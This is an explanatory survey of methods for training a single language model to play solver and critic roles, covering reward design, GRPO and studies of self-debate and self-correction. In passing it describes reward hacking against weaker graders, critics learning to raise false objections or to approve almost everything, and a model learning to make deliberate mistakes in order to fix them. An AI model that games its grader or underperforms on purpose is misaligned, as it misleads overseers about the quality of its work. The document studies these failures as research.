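# Training one language model to argue against itself

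## How one network can take two sides

A large language model can argue both sides of a question by proposing an answer in one role and attacking it in another. Then either the model commits to a final answer or a grader decides which side was right. Almost any chatbot will do this on request, but training a model to do it well is harder, and researchers tried several quite different methods in 2025 and 2026.

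Two practical problems drive the work. Language models often abandon a correct answer when someone argues against it, and Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, found that training for accuracy alone does not cure this. The other problem is grading. A model that outgrows its grader can earn high scores with answers that only look right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, therefore trained a critic to point out errors that a weaker grader might miss. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model scores another.)

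### Policies, traces and roles

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the network uses the text so far, its *context*, to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token is then drawn according to those probabilities and added to the text. A model viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities is called a *policy*. The network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the rule. Training changes the weights, which changes the probabilities.

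A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, separate from the answer itself. A well-known example comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers told a model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but did not specify what the reasoning should contain. In one trace from the middle of training, the model squared both sides of an equation, continued for a few lines, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again, though nobody had asked it to disagree with itself.

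A *role* is a part that the policy plays. An instruction or a tag indicates which role the network should play next, but the text it can read in that role and what training rewards it for matter just as much. *SPICE* (2025) uses a single network for two roles that differ in all three respects. In one role, the model reads a document and writes a question about it. In the other, it answers the question without the document and earns a point if its answer matches the one in the document. Training a policy on exchanges with itself is called *self-play*. When the exchange is an argument, the standard roles are a *solver*, which proposes an answer, and a *critic*, which looks for errors in it.

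### How a checkable reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, something scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A *checkable reward* is a score obtained by comparing the answer with a reference or running a test. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) in the literature.

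DeepSeek's program compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran computer code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to outputs that used the tags properly. Nothing else in the trace affected the score, so a careful self-examination earned the same reward as a page of nonsense if both led to the correct answer. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

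The usual algorithm for turning such scores into changes of weight is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the workhorse of the field. An older algorithm, PPO, needed a second network of about the same size as the first to estimate how well an output ought to score. GRPO does without it. The program samples a group of outputs for the same question and compares each with the rest:

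A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the reward of one output, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group. A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the output scored than the others for the same question. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

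If every output in the group scores the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) discard such questions for this reason in *Learning from Self-Debate*. The formula also gives only one advantage per output, and the standard version applies it to every token, whether the token belongs to the decisive step or to a mistake along the way. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, but it needs an extra model to do the scoring.

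### Context, weights and reward

Anyone who trains a solver and a critic has to decide separately whether the two share a context, weights, and a reward, so methods with similar names can differ a good deal.

When the solver and critic share a context, the critic's text comes directly after the solver's, and the network generates every word of the criticism with all of the solver's reasoning as input. When they have separate contexts, the designer chooses what the critic receives. Kenton and colleagues gave their critic the question and the solver's visible solution, but hid the reasoning behind it.

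With shared weights, one set of parameters plays every role, so an update made for the critic also changes the solver. The usual alternative is to give roles separate *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that modify a frozen model. Swapping adapters changes the model's behavior and requires fewer extra weights than a second network. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared a single adapter for all roles with one adapter for each type of role. A designer can also leave one role untrained, as *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) did in one comparison, on a model that handles images and text. Saving memory is a strong reason to share weights. Kenton and colleagues point out that separate weights would have doubled the memory their models took up, but warn that two roles sharing weights may interfere with each other's learning.

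The two roles can share a single reward, each role can have its own, or only one role can be rewarded. If the two rewards always add up to the same total, one role gains exactly what the other loses, and the reward is called *constant-sum*.

In the loosest arrangement, the model argues with itself freely within a single reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle and rewarded it only for right answers in the right format. As training went on, its traces contained more passages in which one line of thought contradicted another. Nothing in the traces marks where one side stops and the other begins, so the researchers used a second language model to identify the voices.

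Tags show which side is speaking, and a tagged stretch of a trace written in one role is called a *role segment*. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) describes a prompt for a debate among several voices in one trace. The reward covers accuracy and format, with a bonus when the trace returns to an earlier voice, going from A to B and back to A. The trace can earn this bonus even if voice B hasn't found a real mistake.

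Other methods use the same weights but give the critic its own context. In Abbasloo and Cheng's method, the model answers a question, then argues against its answer in a fresh context. It then returns to its first role, judges the criticism and answers again. They call these three turns thesis, antithesis and synthesis. Kenton and colleagues stop after the criticism and pass the exchange between the solver ("Alice") and the critic ("Bob") to a separate judge. Liu and colleagues' model reads two of its own earlier solutions, which often conflict, and works out a final answer, so it has no critic in the strict sense.

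| Arrangement | Context | Weights | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free argument in one trace | Shared | Shared | One, for the final answer and format | Kim and colleagues |
| Tagged voices in one trace | Shared | Shared | One, with a part for switching voices | *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* |
| Separate contexts, unpaid critic | Separate | Shared | Answering turns only | Abbasloo and Cheng |
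| Separate contexts, opposed rewards | Separate | Shared | Constant-sum, from a judge | Kenton and colleagues |
| Separate adapter for a role | Separate | Shared base, separate adapters | The same outcome reward for every role | Zeng and colleagues |

### Four traces and two ways to pay for them

A small example shows how much depends on the reward. Suppose a model answers one question four times. Each trace holds a solver segment with a draft answer, a critic segment, and a final answer, and the final answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0 against an answer key. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) calculates the standard deviation this way, dividing by the number of outputs. Dividing by one less would give advantages of 0.87 instead of 1, with the same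 signs.

| Trace | Solver's draft | Critic's segment | Final score | Advantage of both roles under one reward | Critic's advantage if it earns 1 − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Finds the error | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | Right | Approves | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | Right | Raises a false objection, which the final answer accepts | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | Wrong | Approves | 0 | −1 | +1 |

When each trace gets a single reward, every token in trace 1 gets +1, including the solver's wrong draft, and every token in trace 3 gets −1, including a draft that was right. Some of this noise averages out over thousands of questions, but the solver and critic still share every reward, so within any trace the critic's text becomes more probable exactly when the solver's does. The critic therefore learns to write whatever tends to accompany a right final answer, which may be a real correction or, if the solver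 is usually right, mere approval.

Zeng and colleagues trained a team of this kind, in which a "generator" (the solver) answers, an "evaluator" (the critic) accepts the answer or sends it back, and both receive the same reward for the outcome. On mathematics problems, the evaluator learned mainly to send back answers that had hit the length limit before they were finished, which is much easier than finding a flaw in an argument. Sending them back helped because the generator learned to complete them on the next turn.

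Now suppose the solver's reward is r, the score of the final answer, and the critic's is 1 − r. The critic's rewards become 0, 0, 1 and 1, and its signs reverse. In this example, training makes the correction in trace 1 less probable and the false objection in trace 3 more probable, because a critic that can change the final answer gets the most reward by making it wrong. To assign separate rewards, the training program needs tags or separate contexts that show which tokens belong to which role.

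A method with opposed rewards therefore has to fix the solver's answer before the critic writes. An answer key then cannot be used to split the reward between them, because it gives the same r whatever the critique contains. Several critiques of one solution would all earn the same reward, and every advantage would be zero. A key could still reward the critic for correctly calling the solution right or wrong, but the critic's reward would not depend on the solver losing. For the two sides to compete, a *judge* has to read the critique and let it affect the verdict. A judge is a model or person whose verdict sets the reward, as in the 2018 debate proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

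Kenton and colleagues used a smaller model from Google's Gemini family as the judge and sampled eight verdicts on each exchange. If six of the eight favour the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic now gains by making the judge doubt the solution, which rewards finding real errors only to the extent that the judge can tell them from invented ones. Some methods with opposed rewards, such as the language games in *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), also compare each role's reward with that role's own average, since one side may win more often.

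### An instruction is not an incentive

Telling a model to disagree does not by itself create opposed incentives. *iMAD* (2025) prompts a model to argue against its own answer, with the instruction that "this is not optional", but no reward depends on how good the counter-argument is.

Abbasloo and Cheng do train the model on the exchange, but their critic too relies on instruction alone. Its prompt requires it to dispute the answer even when the answer looks correct, and only the answering turns, which include the ruling on the criticism, are rewarded. They deliberately left the critic unrewarded so that it would not learn to soften its attacks. Because the turns share weights, though, training on the answering turns can still change how the critic writes. Liu and colleagues score a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1 in both of their turns, so the two solutions may contradict each other,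 but neither turn gains from the other's failure.

When instruction and reward conflict, the evidence so far suggests that the model follows the reward. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, one version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws. This critic often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training, by which time it had learned the same nitpicking style as a critic that earned the same reward, 1 − r, but was prompted to make the strongest case against the solver.

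Researchers use the word "debate" for teams as well as for opponents, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether the agents take opposing sides. *MADA-RL* (2026), for example, uses it to mean that critics read the group's answers and then revise them, with "no claim of explicit argumentation or persuasion between agents".

### Four views and four disputed questions

Researchers disagree about which of these arrangements produces an argument worth having, and four views stand out.

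- A single trace can hold a real argument, since a reward for right answers is enough to make a model question its own reasoning to good effect.
- The critic needs its own context and the answer needs a check, because a critic that writes on from the solver's reasoning is liable to repeat its mistakes.
- The two sides need opposed rewards and a judge, because a critic on the solver's team can earn as much by agreeing as by checking.
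- A network cannot supply its own opposition, because a critic with the solver's weights also has the solver's blind spots.

The evidence for and against them turns on four questions.

- Do the roles stay separate when they share weights, or does training one of them blur the other?
- Do the roles collude, or collapse into agreement, once agreeing pays as well as checking?
- Do the roles learn to win over the grader instead of finding errors?
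- Does the written argument show what decided the answer, or could the model have reached the same answer without it?

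## The view that a single trace can hold a real argument

The simplest way to make one network argue with itself is to keep the whole argument in one trace, because no program then has to pass text between prompts or decide when the critic's turn comes. Supporters of this view also make the bolder claim that rewarding right answers should be enough to produce self-criticism, even if nobody asks for it. They reason that a trace is more likely to end in a right answer if the model catches its own mistakes.

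Kim and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They call a trace of this kind a "society of thought" and draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved for argument between people. Some of their evidence is correlational and comes from comparing finished traces, and the rest is experimental.

### Counting disagreements in finished traces

The comparison covers 8,262 problems from six benchmarks in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, answered all of them, as did four instruction-tuned models, which had learned to follow requests but without the same training in long reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 pairs naturally with R1, and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ, because each pair shares a base model.

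Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each trace and counted four behaviours:

- question-answering, where the trace poses a question and later answers it
- perspective shift, a move to a different idea, assumption or approach
- conflict of perspectives, where the trace disagrees with or corrects something, as in "Wait, that can't be right"
- reconciliation, where it fits conflicting views together

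A human rater's counts agreed most closely with Gemini's for conflict, with an intraclass correlation of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement). The correlations for the other three behaviours were between 0.63 and 0.74.

In one organic chemistry problem, R1's trace contains an objection to its own reading of a molecule: "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." V3's trace on the same problem contains no such objection and arrives at a wrong answer, "8 is a reasonable estimate".

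To compare the models across all the problems, Kim and colleagues estimated how much more likely a reasoning model's trace was to show each behaviour more than once. They compared traces on the same problem and adjusted for length, since each behaviour has more chances to appear in a longer trace. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
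|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Perspective shift | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 1.2 (not significant, p = 0.127) | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 |

Conflict is the most important measure for a claim about argument, and the results differ between the two pairs of models. QwQ's traces contain far more conflict than its partner's, but R1's do not once length is taken into account. The main text reports the other three gaps for R1 but leaves this one to a supplementary table. A second labelling scheme, which the sociologist Robert Bales devised for small groups, puts R1 16.2 points ahead on "negative" roles, but that category includes expressions of uncertainty as well as disagreement, so the gap does not establish that R1 disagrees with itself more. The evidence that reasoning models question themselves and change approach more often is strong, but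 the evidence that they contradict themselves more often is strong only for QwQ.

Kim and colleagues used a loose standard for counting the voices in a trace. Their prompt to Gemini listed words such as "but", "wait" and "actually" as signs of a new voice, along with any shift from calculating to verifying. By that standard, a person who adds up a bill and then checks the total has two voices. The researchers tested Gemini on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true number at 0.86. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test didn't measure how often Gemini would find several voices in one person's thinking.

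Two more correlations support the view. R1's traces contain more of these behaviours on harder problems, with about six conflicts on a typical graduate-level science question compared with half of one on a Boolean expression. Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to divide up the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy, which they put at 26 percentage points. They attributed 7 points directly to conversational behaviours and social roles, and 1 more to the effect of these on habits such as checking and backtracking. The parts they report add up to only 14 points, so the shares are hard to interpret. None of this shows that the arguing produced the right answers. Reinforcement learning changed much else about these models, and a model that reasons better may simply write more questions.

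### Turning up the surprise

For causal evidence, Kim and colleagues altered a model's internal activations while it was writing. They used a small Llama model that had been distilled from R1, meaning that it had learned to imitate R1's output. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, gave them 32,768 features to choose from. They picked one that is active on words like "Oh!" in conversation and summarised it as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgment. At every token, they added that feature's direction to the activations in a middle layer:

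h′ = h + s × d

Here h is the original activation, d is the feature's direction and s is the strength of the push.

The test was Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, the model's accuracy rose from 27.1% with no push to 54.8% at a strength of +10, and fell to 23.8% at −10. The positive push also added about two question-and-answer exchanges and one conflict per trace, after adjustment for length, and nearly six explicit checks of a result against the target.

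Adding this feature clearly makes the model better at Countdown, but disagreement may not be the reason. Persistence helps in Countdown, and the accuracy figures are not adjusted for the length of the trace. In one example, the unsteered model tries the puzzle once and submits an answer containing numbers it was never given. The steered model tries one combination after another until it finds (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. That looks more like a longer search than an argument. Kim and colleagues estimated that about 7 percentage points of the gain came through checking, subgoals and similar habits, and another 23 came through none of the habits in their analysis.

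Their control experiment suggests that this one feature matters more than conversational features in general. They steered the model with 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, each on 16 puzzles. The conversational features did better by 4.2 points, a real difference but small compared with the 27.7-point gain from the surprise marker.

### Rewarding answers and getting self-criticism

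Kim and colleagues trained the small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on right answers alone. It is a base model with three billion parameters and no instruction tuning. Its reward was 0.9 for a correct Countdown answer plus 0.1 for the right format. They used PPO, and a trial run with GRPO ended at nearly the same reward (0.575 against 0.567).

Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question-answering increased first, followed by conflicts and perspective shifts. After about step 160, the model began to reach answers with fewer shifts. Reconciliation barely increased, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the approaches compete rather than combine.

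This is the best evidence for the bolder claim. Training did not directly reward questions or conflicts, yet both became more common. This shows that training on answers can produce these behaviours. Accuracy rose at the same time, but that does not show that the behaviours caused the increase.

What the labeller counted as conflict also matters. Kim and colleagues print a trace from step 120 to show that two voices have emerged. The first voice tries four sums, noting after each that the result isn't the target, 14. Gemini counted four conflicts of perspectives in that passage, but no disagreements under Bales's scheme. The second voice contributes remarks such as "Again, no luck", and the trace ends without a solution. Comparing each result with the target is useful self-checking, but it is much easier than finding the flaw in an argument, because the number to check against is given in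 the puzzle.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a conversational style helps a model learn. They had a larger Qwen model write solutions to 600 problems, both as a discussion among two to four characters with different personalities and as a monologue. All the solutions reached the right answer. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the small model on one form or the other, then gave each copy the same reinforcement learning on Countdown.

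The dialogue copies learned faster, reaching about 38% accuracy by step 40, against 28% for the monologue copies. With a different base model, Llama-3.2-3B, the accuracies at step 150 were 40% and 18%. Kim and colleagues write in the main text that the dialogue models reach a higher final accuracy, but in a figure caption they write that the two groups eventually converge. The Qwen model with no preliminary fine-tuning also caught up, and by then its traces had become more conversational.

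Because the problems and answers were the same, the training text must have caused the difference in speed. But the dialogues and monologues differed in more than the number of voices. The prompt for the dialogues mentioned that disagreements could help, and the resulting conversations contain mistakes that another character corrects. In one, the first character wrongly rules out a pair of factors and the second objects. The monologue on the same problem contains no such mistake. The copies trained on dialogues may therefore have learned faster because their training text included corrected errors. Monologues with the same errors and corrections, which Kim and colleagues did not test, might have worked as well.

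They found that the benefit carried over to a different task. Models fine-tuned on Countdown dialogues learned to identify false political claims faster than models with no fine-tuning, although the comparison did not include models fine-tuned on monologues.

### A cast of characters

If conversation helps, a designer can ask for it directly. In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prompted models to reason by setting a scene, inventing characters with different expertise, and having them talk until they agreed on an answer. They then used PPO to train QwQ-32B and a Qwen base model of the same size on mathematics and science questions, rewarding answers that matched the reference. Both models learned the format, but the base model's conversations read more naturally, while QwQ's characters tended to deliver monologues in turn.

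Shu and colleagues thought monologues tend to stick to one strategy and lose focus, so they designed a test around those weaknesses. They joined up to ten unrelated questions into a single prompt, sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and scored the share of questions answered correctly. In one trace, the original QwQ switched between questions without finishing any, and in another it answered the first and ignored the other four.

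On single questions, the dialogue version of QwQ did slightly worse than the original on all three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 63.1% against the original's 65.9%. With ten questions in a prompt, it did better on all three, scoring 37.7% against 26.7% on AIME 2024, 52.2% against 45.7% on GPQA Diamond, and 91.5% against 89.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

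The pattern suggests that the characters help with organisation more than with criticism. In one example, the model closes a scene in the "Quantum Café" and opens another in the "Theoretical Physics Hall" with a new cast, which keeps the reasoning about one question separate from the next. If the characters were catching each other's errors, they would probably help on single questions too. Disagreement earned no extra reward in training, since any conversation that reached the right answer earned the same. Shu and colleagues also compared their model with the original QwQ, not with a copy given the same extra training in monologue form, so some of the gain may come from the training itself.

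### A solver and a critic in one pass

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, come closer to a real contest of roles. In their method, SPOC, the model writes a complete solution, then a short critique that ends in "Yes" or "No". "Yes" ends the response. "No" leads to another solution and another critique, and so on until the critic approves. All of this happens in one continuous generation, with no outside prompt to trigger the check. (The paper's names for the solver and critic are "solution proposer" and "verifier".)

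Ordinary models don't write this way, so Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on examples it had helped to write. For each question, they sampled several solutions and kept the question only if some were right and some wrong. They then showed the model a correct solution beside another attempt and asked it to judge the attempt and explain any error in at most two sentences, without mentioning the comparison. They built two kinds of trace from these pieces. One went from a wrong solution to a critique to a correct solution, and the other from a correct solution to an approval. Using about equal amounts of each made the critic more accurate and later training more stable. The fine-tuning skipped the wrong solutions, so the model was not trained to write them.

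The model wrote its example critiques with access to a correct solution. Once trained, it has to produce the same kind of critique without one to compare against, which is harder.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each message:

- the solver earns 1 if its answer matches the key, and 0 otherwise
- the critic earns 1 if its verdict on that answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

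Rewarding the solver and critic separately removes much of the noise from giving a whole trace one reward. If a trace contains a wrong draft and a justified "No", the draft earns 0 and the verdict earns 1. But the rewards are not opposed, since both roles earn 1 when the critic approves a right answer, and the critic gains nothing from the solver's failure.

In most of their experiments, Zhao and colleagues used RAFT, an algorithm that samples several traces for a question, picks one with a correct final answer, and trains the model to make that trace more likely. In a variant, they used all the traces and computed an advantage for each message, comparing first solutions with other first solutions, first verdicts with other first verdicts, and so on.

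Accuracy improved on most tests. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B went from 52.2% to 61.0%, and Llama-3.1-70B from 65.8% to 77.4%. Much of the larger model's gain came from reinforcement learning in general, since the same algorithm without a critic raised its accuracy to 74.2%. Without a critic, the smaller model reached only 55.2%. Llama-3.3-70B, a stronger starting point, gained 2.2 points on MATH-500, but its accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fell from 26.7% to 23.3%.

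The gains look largest for models distilled from R1, but they should be interpreted with caution. One 70-billion-parameter model rose from 82.8% to 94.6% on MATH-500. Most of that gain made up for a mismatch in format, since the untrained model scored 94.3% when Zhao and colleagues ran it with R1's own tokenizer and chat format. More of the gain remained on AIME 2024, where the model scored 76.7% after training, compared with 65.9% for the untrained model in its proper format.

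Zhao and colleagues also tried two other reward schemes on the 8B model. Rewarding only the solver gave 59.8% on MATH-500, and rewarding both roles whenever the solution was right gave 58.4%, compared with 61.0% for the standard scheme. An accurate critic seems to help, but the gap between 61.0% and 59.8% is six problems out of 500, and each alternative did better than the standard scheme on one of the two smaller tests.

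Nearly all the benefit of training with a critic went into the solver's first answer. If the improvement came from the critic's feedback on those answers, second attempts should account for much of it, but they account for very little. The 8B model's first answers on MATH-500 were already 59.0% correct, and its second attempts added 2.0 points, as 18 wrong answers became right and 8 right answers became wrong. Second attempts added 0.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B and nothing for Llama-3.3-70B. Zhao and colleagues expected this, since their rewards favour a right answer and a correct approval from the start.

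### A critic that approves almost everything

The critics' first verdicts on MATH-500 show why there were so few corrections. The table's last column gives the accuracy of a critic that approves every answer.

| Model | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Critic's accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 266 of 295 | 70 of 205 | 80.2% | 59.0% |
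| Llama-3.1-70B | 385 of 385 | 100 of 115 | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 385 of 389 | 87 of 111 | 81.8% | 77.8% |

Llama-3.1-70B's critic approved all 385 right answers and 100 of the 115 wrong ones. Its 385 correct approvals and 15 correct rejections make 400 of 500, which matches the 80.0% overall accuracy that Zhao and colleagues report. But they also report that 10 right answers received a second attempt, although the critic had rejected none. They don't explain the difference, though ten cases out of 500 would not change the overall pattern.

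The three critics have about the same overall accuracy, but the 8B critic catches about two thirds of the wrong answers, while Llama-3.1-70B's catches 13%. The larger critic's approval therefore raises the chance that an answer is right only from 77.0% to 79.4%, compared with 59.0% to 79.2% for the 8B critic. The larger critic rarely rejects an answer, but all 15 of its rejections were justified.

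The critics show a different weakness on harder tests. On AIME 2024, Llama-3.1-70B's critic approved 6 of 7 right answers and 19 of 23 wrong ones, so its verdict hardly depended on whether the answer was correct. The 8B critic rejected all 30 answers and was 97% accurate only because 29 of them were wrong.

The reward probably contributes to this. When the solver is usually right, a critic rewarded for correct verdicts can get most of the available reward by always approving. RAFT may add to the problem because it trains on traces that end in a right answer, and when the solver is strong, those traces seldom contain a justified "No". On MATH-500, about 387 of Llama-3.1-70B's traces ended in a right answer, and only 5 of those had recovered from a wrong first attempt. The critic therefore gets few examples of successful fault-finding, and fewer as the solver improves. This is close to collapse,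 where a role's output stops depending on what it is supposed to assess.

The solver's text can also sound self-critical without being so. In a sample response from Llama-3.1-70B, the solver writes at its third step that 2009 is prime, which is false (2009 = 7 × 7 × 41). Over the next eight steps, it repeatedly proposes a new approach and once writes that "our analysis has been misguided", but each time it then repeats that 2009 is prime. A labeller that counts phrases such as "we must reconsider" could find a lot of conflict here, even though the solver never disputes the false claim.

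### Solving again or checking

Part of the trouble may be how a critic inside the trace checks an answer. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two methods. In "problem-solving" verification, the model solves the problem again and compares the answers. In "confirmative" verification, it checks the answer in a different way, without re-solving the problem. For an equation, that might mean substituting the proposed value and checking that both sides are equal. Ma and colleagues found that models tend to re-solve the problem even when told not to, so they filtered their training examples to keep only confirmative verification.

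Ma and colleagues compared re-solving with confirmative checks on MATH-500, using three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Over all checks, re-solving was more accurate by 14 to 16 percentage points. But on the first check of each trace, it leaned towards approval, recognising 87% to 91% of right answers and only 57% to 67% of wrong ones. Confirmative checks recognised fewer right answers (76% to 83%) but more wrong ones (68% to 78%). They suggest that a model that re-solves the problem is more influenced by the solution it has just written, and so tends to repeat its mistake.

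They chose confirmative checks for training despite the lower overall accuracy, because a critic can score well by approving everything when most answers are right. Their fine-tuning examples contained up to four attempts at a problem, with more for harder problems. The wrong attempts came from the model's own output, so that it would learn to recognise its own errors. The model was trained to produce the checks and the final correct solution but, as in SPOC, not the wrong attempts.

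Training on only 3,111 such examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 81.6%. The checking format doesn't explain all of the gain, because the same number of long traces copied from a stronger reasoning model, an early version of QwQ, raised the score to 80.2%. The original textbook-style solutions raised it only to 58.0%. So the model gained a great deal from examples of extended reasoning, and slightly more when those examples included explicit attempts and checks.

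Reinforcement learning then added a few points. Ma and colleagues tried a reward for the final answer alone, which reached 84.4%, and another that also scored every intermediate solution and check, which reached 83.4%. Scoring every check improved the checks' overall accuracy more, but the reward for the final answer alone consistently improved the share of wrong answers that the model caught. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that a missed error leaves the model with a wrong final answer, whereas a reward for each verdict gives as much credit for an easy approval as for catching a difficult error.

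## The view that the critic needs its own context and the answer a check

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a model checking its work inside the same trace tends to repeat its mistakes. One remedy is to give the critic a separate context, where it reads the solution as someone else's work and is instructed to attack it. The model then reads the attack and gives a final answer, which is scored against an answer key. People who hold this view think a different prompt is enough to make the same weights argue the other side, without a second network. They also think the answer key keeps the two roles from being rewarded for agreeing on a wrong answer.

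Abbasloo and Cheng have developed this idea furthest, in a method they call Self-Disagreement. They wanted a model with "dialectical competence", their term for the ability to keep a right answer when someone argues against it and give up a wrong one when the objection is right.

### Thesis, antithesis and verdict

Each exchange consists of the solver's answer (the thesis), the critic's attack on it (the antithesis) and the solver's final answer (the synthesis). The critic's context contains the question and the thesis, but not the reference answer. The antithesis should include the critic's own answer. The program then adds the antithesis to the solver's conversation, in a prompt that presents it as another agent's.

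The model has to assess the antithesis and label its final answer "correct" or "incorrect" before answering again. It then writes the synthesis with this verdict as part of its input.

The program can check the verdict by comparing the critic's answer with the key, but this tests only the critic's conclusion. If the critic finds a real gap in the solution but gives a wrong answer, the model still earns credit for calling the critic incorrect.

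### What each exchange earns

Each exchange receives one return, R:

R = β·c_S + 0.4·c_v + c_T − 0.5·cap − 0.5·stub − 0.1·(φ_T + φ_v)

Every symbol on the right except β is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not:

- c_T: the first answer is right
- c_v: the verdict on the critic's answer is right
- c_S: the final answer is right
- cap (capitulation): the first answer is right but the final one is wrong
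- stub (stubbornness): the first answer is wrong, the critic's is right, and the final one is still wrong
- φ_T and φ_v: the program cannot read the first answer or the verdict

β is normally 1. It rises to 2 when the solver and the critic are both wrong, because the model then has no right answer to choose and must find a new one. If the program cannot read the first answer or the verdict, it replaces the whole return with −0.75, which makes the 0.1 penalties redundant.

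| First answer | Critic's answer | Verdict on the critic | Final answer | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | "Incorrect" | Right | 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | "Correct" | Wrong | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | "Correct" | Right | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | "Incorrect" | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | "Incorrect" | Right | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 |

The model's reward is 1.9 higher when it keeps a correct answer than when it gives it up, and 1.9 higher when it yields to a critic that is right than when it refuses. Abbasloo and Cheng deliberately made the two penalties equal, because penalizing only capitulation would make the model less willing to correct itself.

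Doubling the reward for a late correction could train the model to make mistakes and then fix them, an exploit that Abbasloo and Cheng had seen in their own code. With these weights, though, the model gets a reward of at most 2.4 after a wrong first answer, no more than it gets for keeping a right one. First-answer accuracy did not fall during training.

The training algorithm is GRPO, with eight exchanges per question and a single advantage for both of the solver's turns.

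### An opponent that nobody trains

The program samples the critic's text from the current weights but leaves that text out of the update. The model therefore learns to respond to criticism, as it would to a user's objection, but is not trained directly to write it.

Abbasloo and Cheng see an advantage in having the critic share the solver's weights instead of using a second model. The solver can ignore everything an outside critic writes if that critic is too weak, or accept all of it if the critic is too strong. Their critic stays at roughly the solver's level throughout training.

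They also chose questions on which criticism would matter, keeping those that the base model got right in more than 5% but at most 60% of 32 attempts. Only 476 of 2,629 questions fell within this *admission band*. The model has no correct answer to defend if it never gets a question right, and few wrong answers to correct if it nearly always does.

Across 256,000 training exchanges, the critic reached the right answer in 43% of cases where the solver was right and 38% where the solver was wrong. So it often supported a right answer despite its instructions, but more often argued for a wrong one. Always trusting it or always ignoring it would have earned less than the full return.

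The model called the critic correct in 41.8% of training exchanges, close to the true rate of 39.5%. On a separate set of questions, it called the critic correct 62.0% of the time, and the true rate was 60.4%. These rates show that the model adjusted to how often the critic was right. They don't show that it could tell when the critic was right, because random verdicts in the same proportions would match the true rates equally well.

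Abbasloo and Cheng also had three frontier models grade the critic's texts. The graders counted 67% as substantive opposition, rejecting vague expressions of doubt and any attack that ended with the solver's own answer.

### Holding and yielding under challenge

Abbasloo and Cheng built a probe of 327 questions and 17 challengers to measure how models behave under challenge. Fifteen challengers were other models, from small open ones to frontier systems. The other two were the tested model in its current state and a frozen copy of it from before training. Each tested model answered each question once, and every challenger argued against that same answer.

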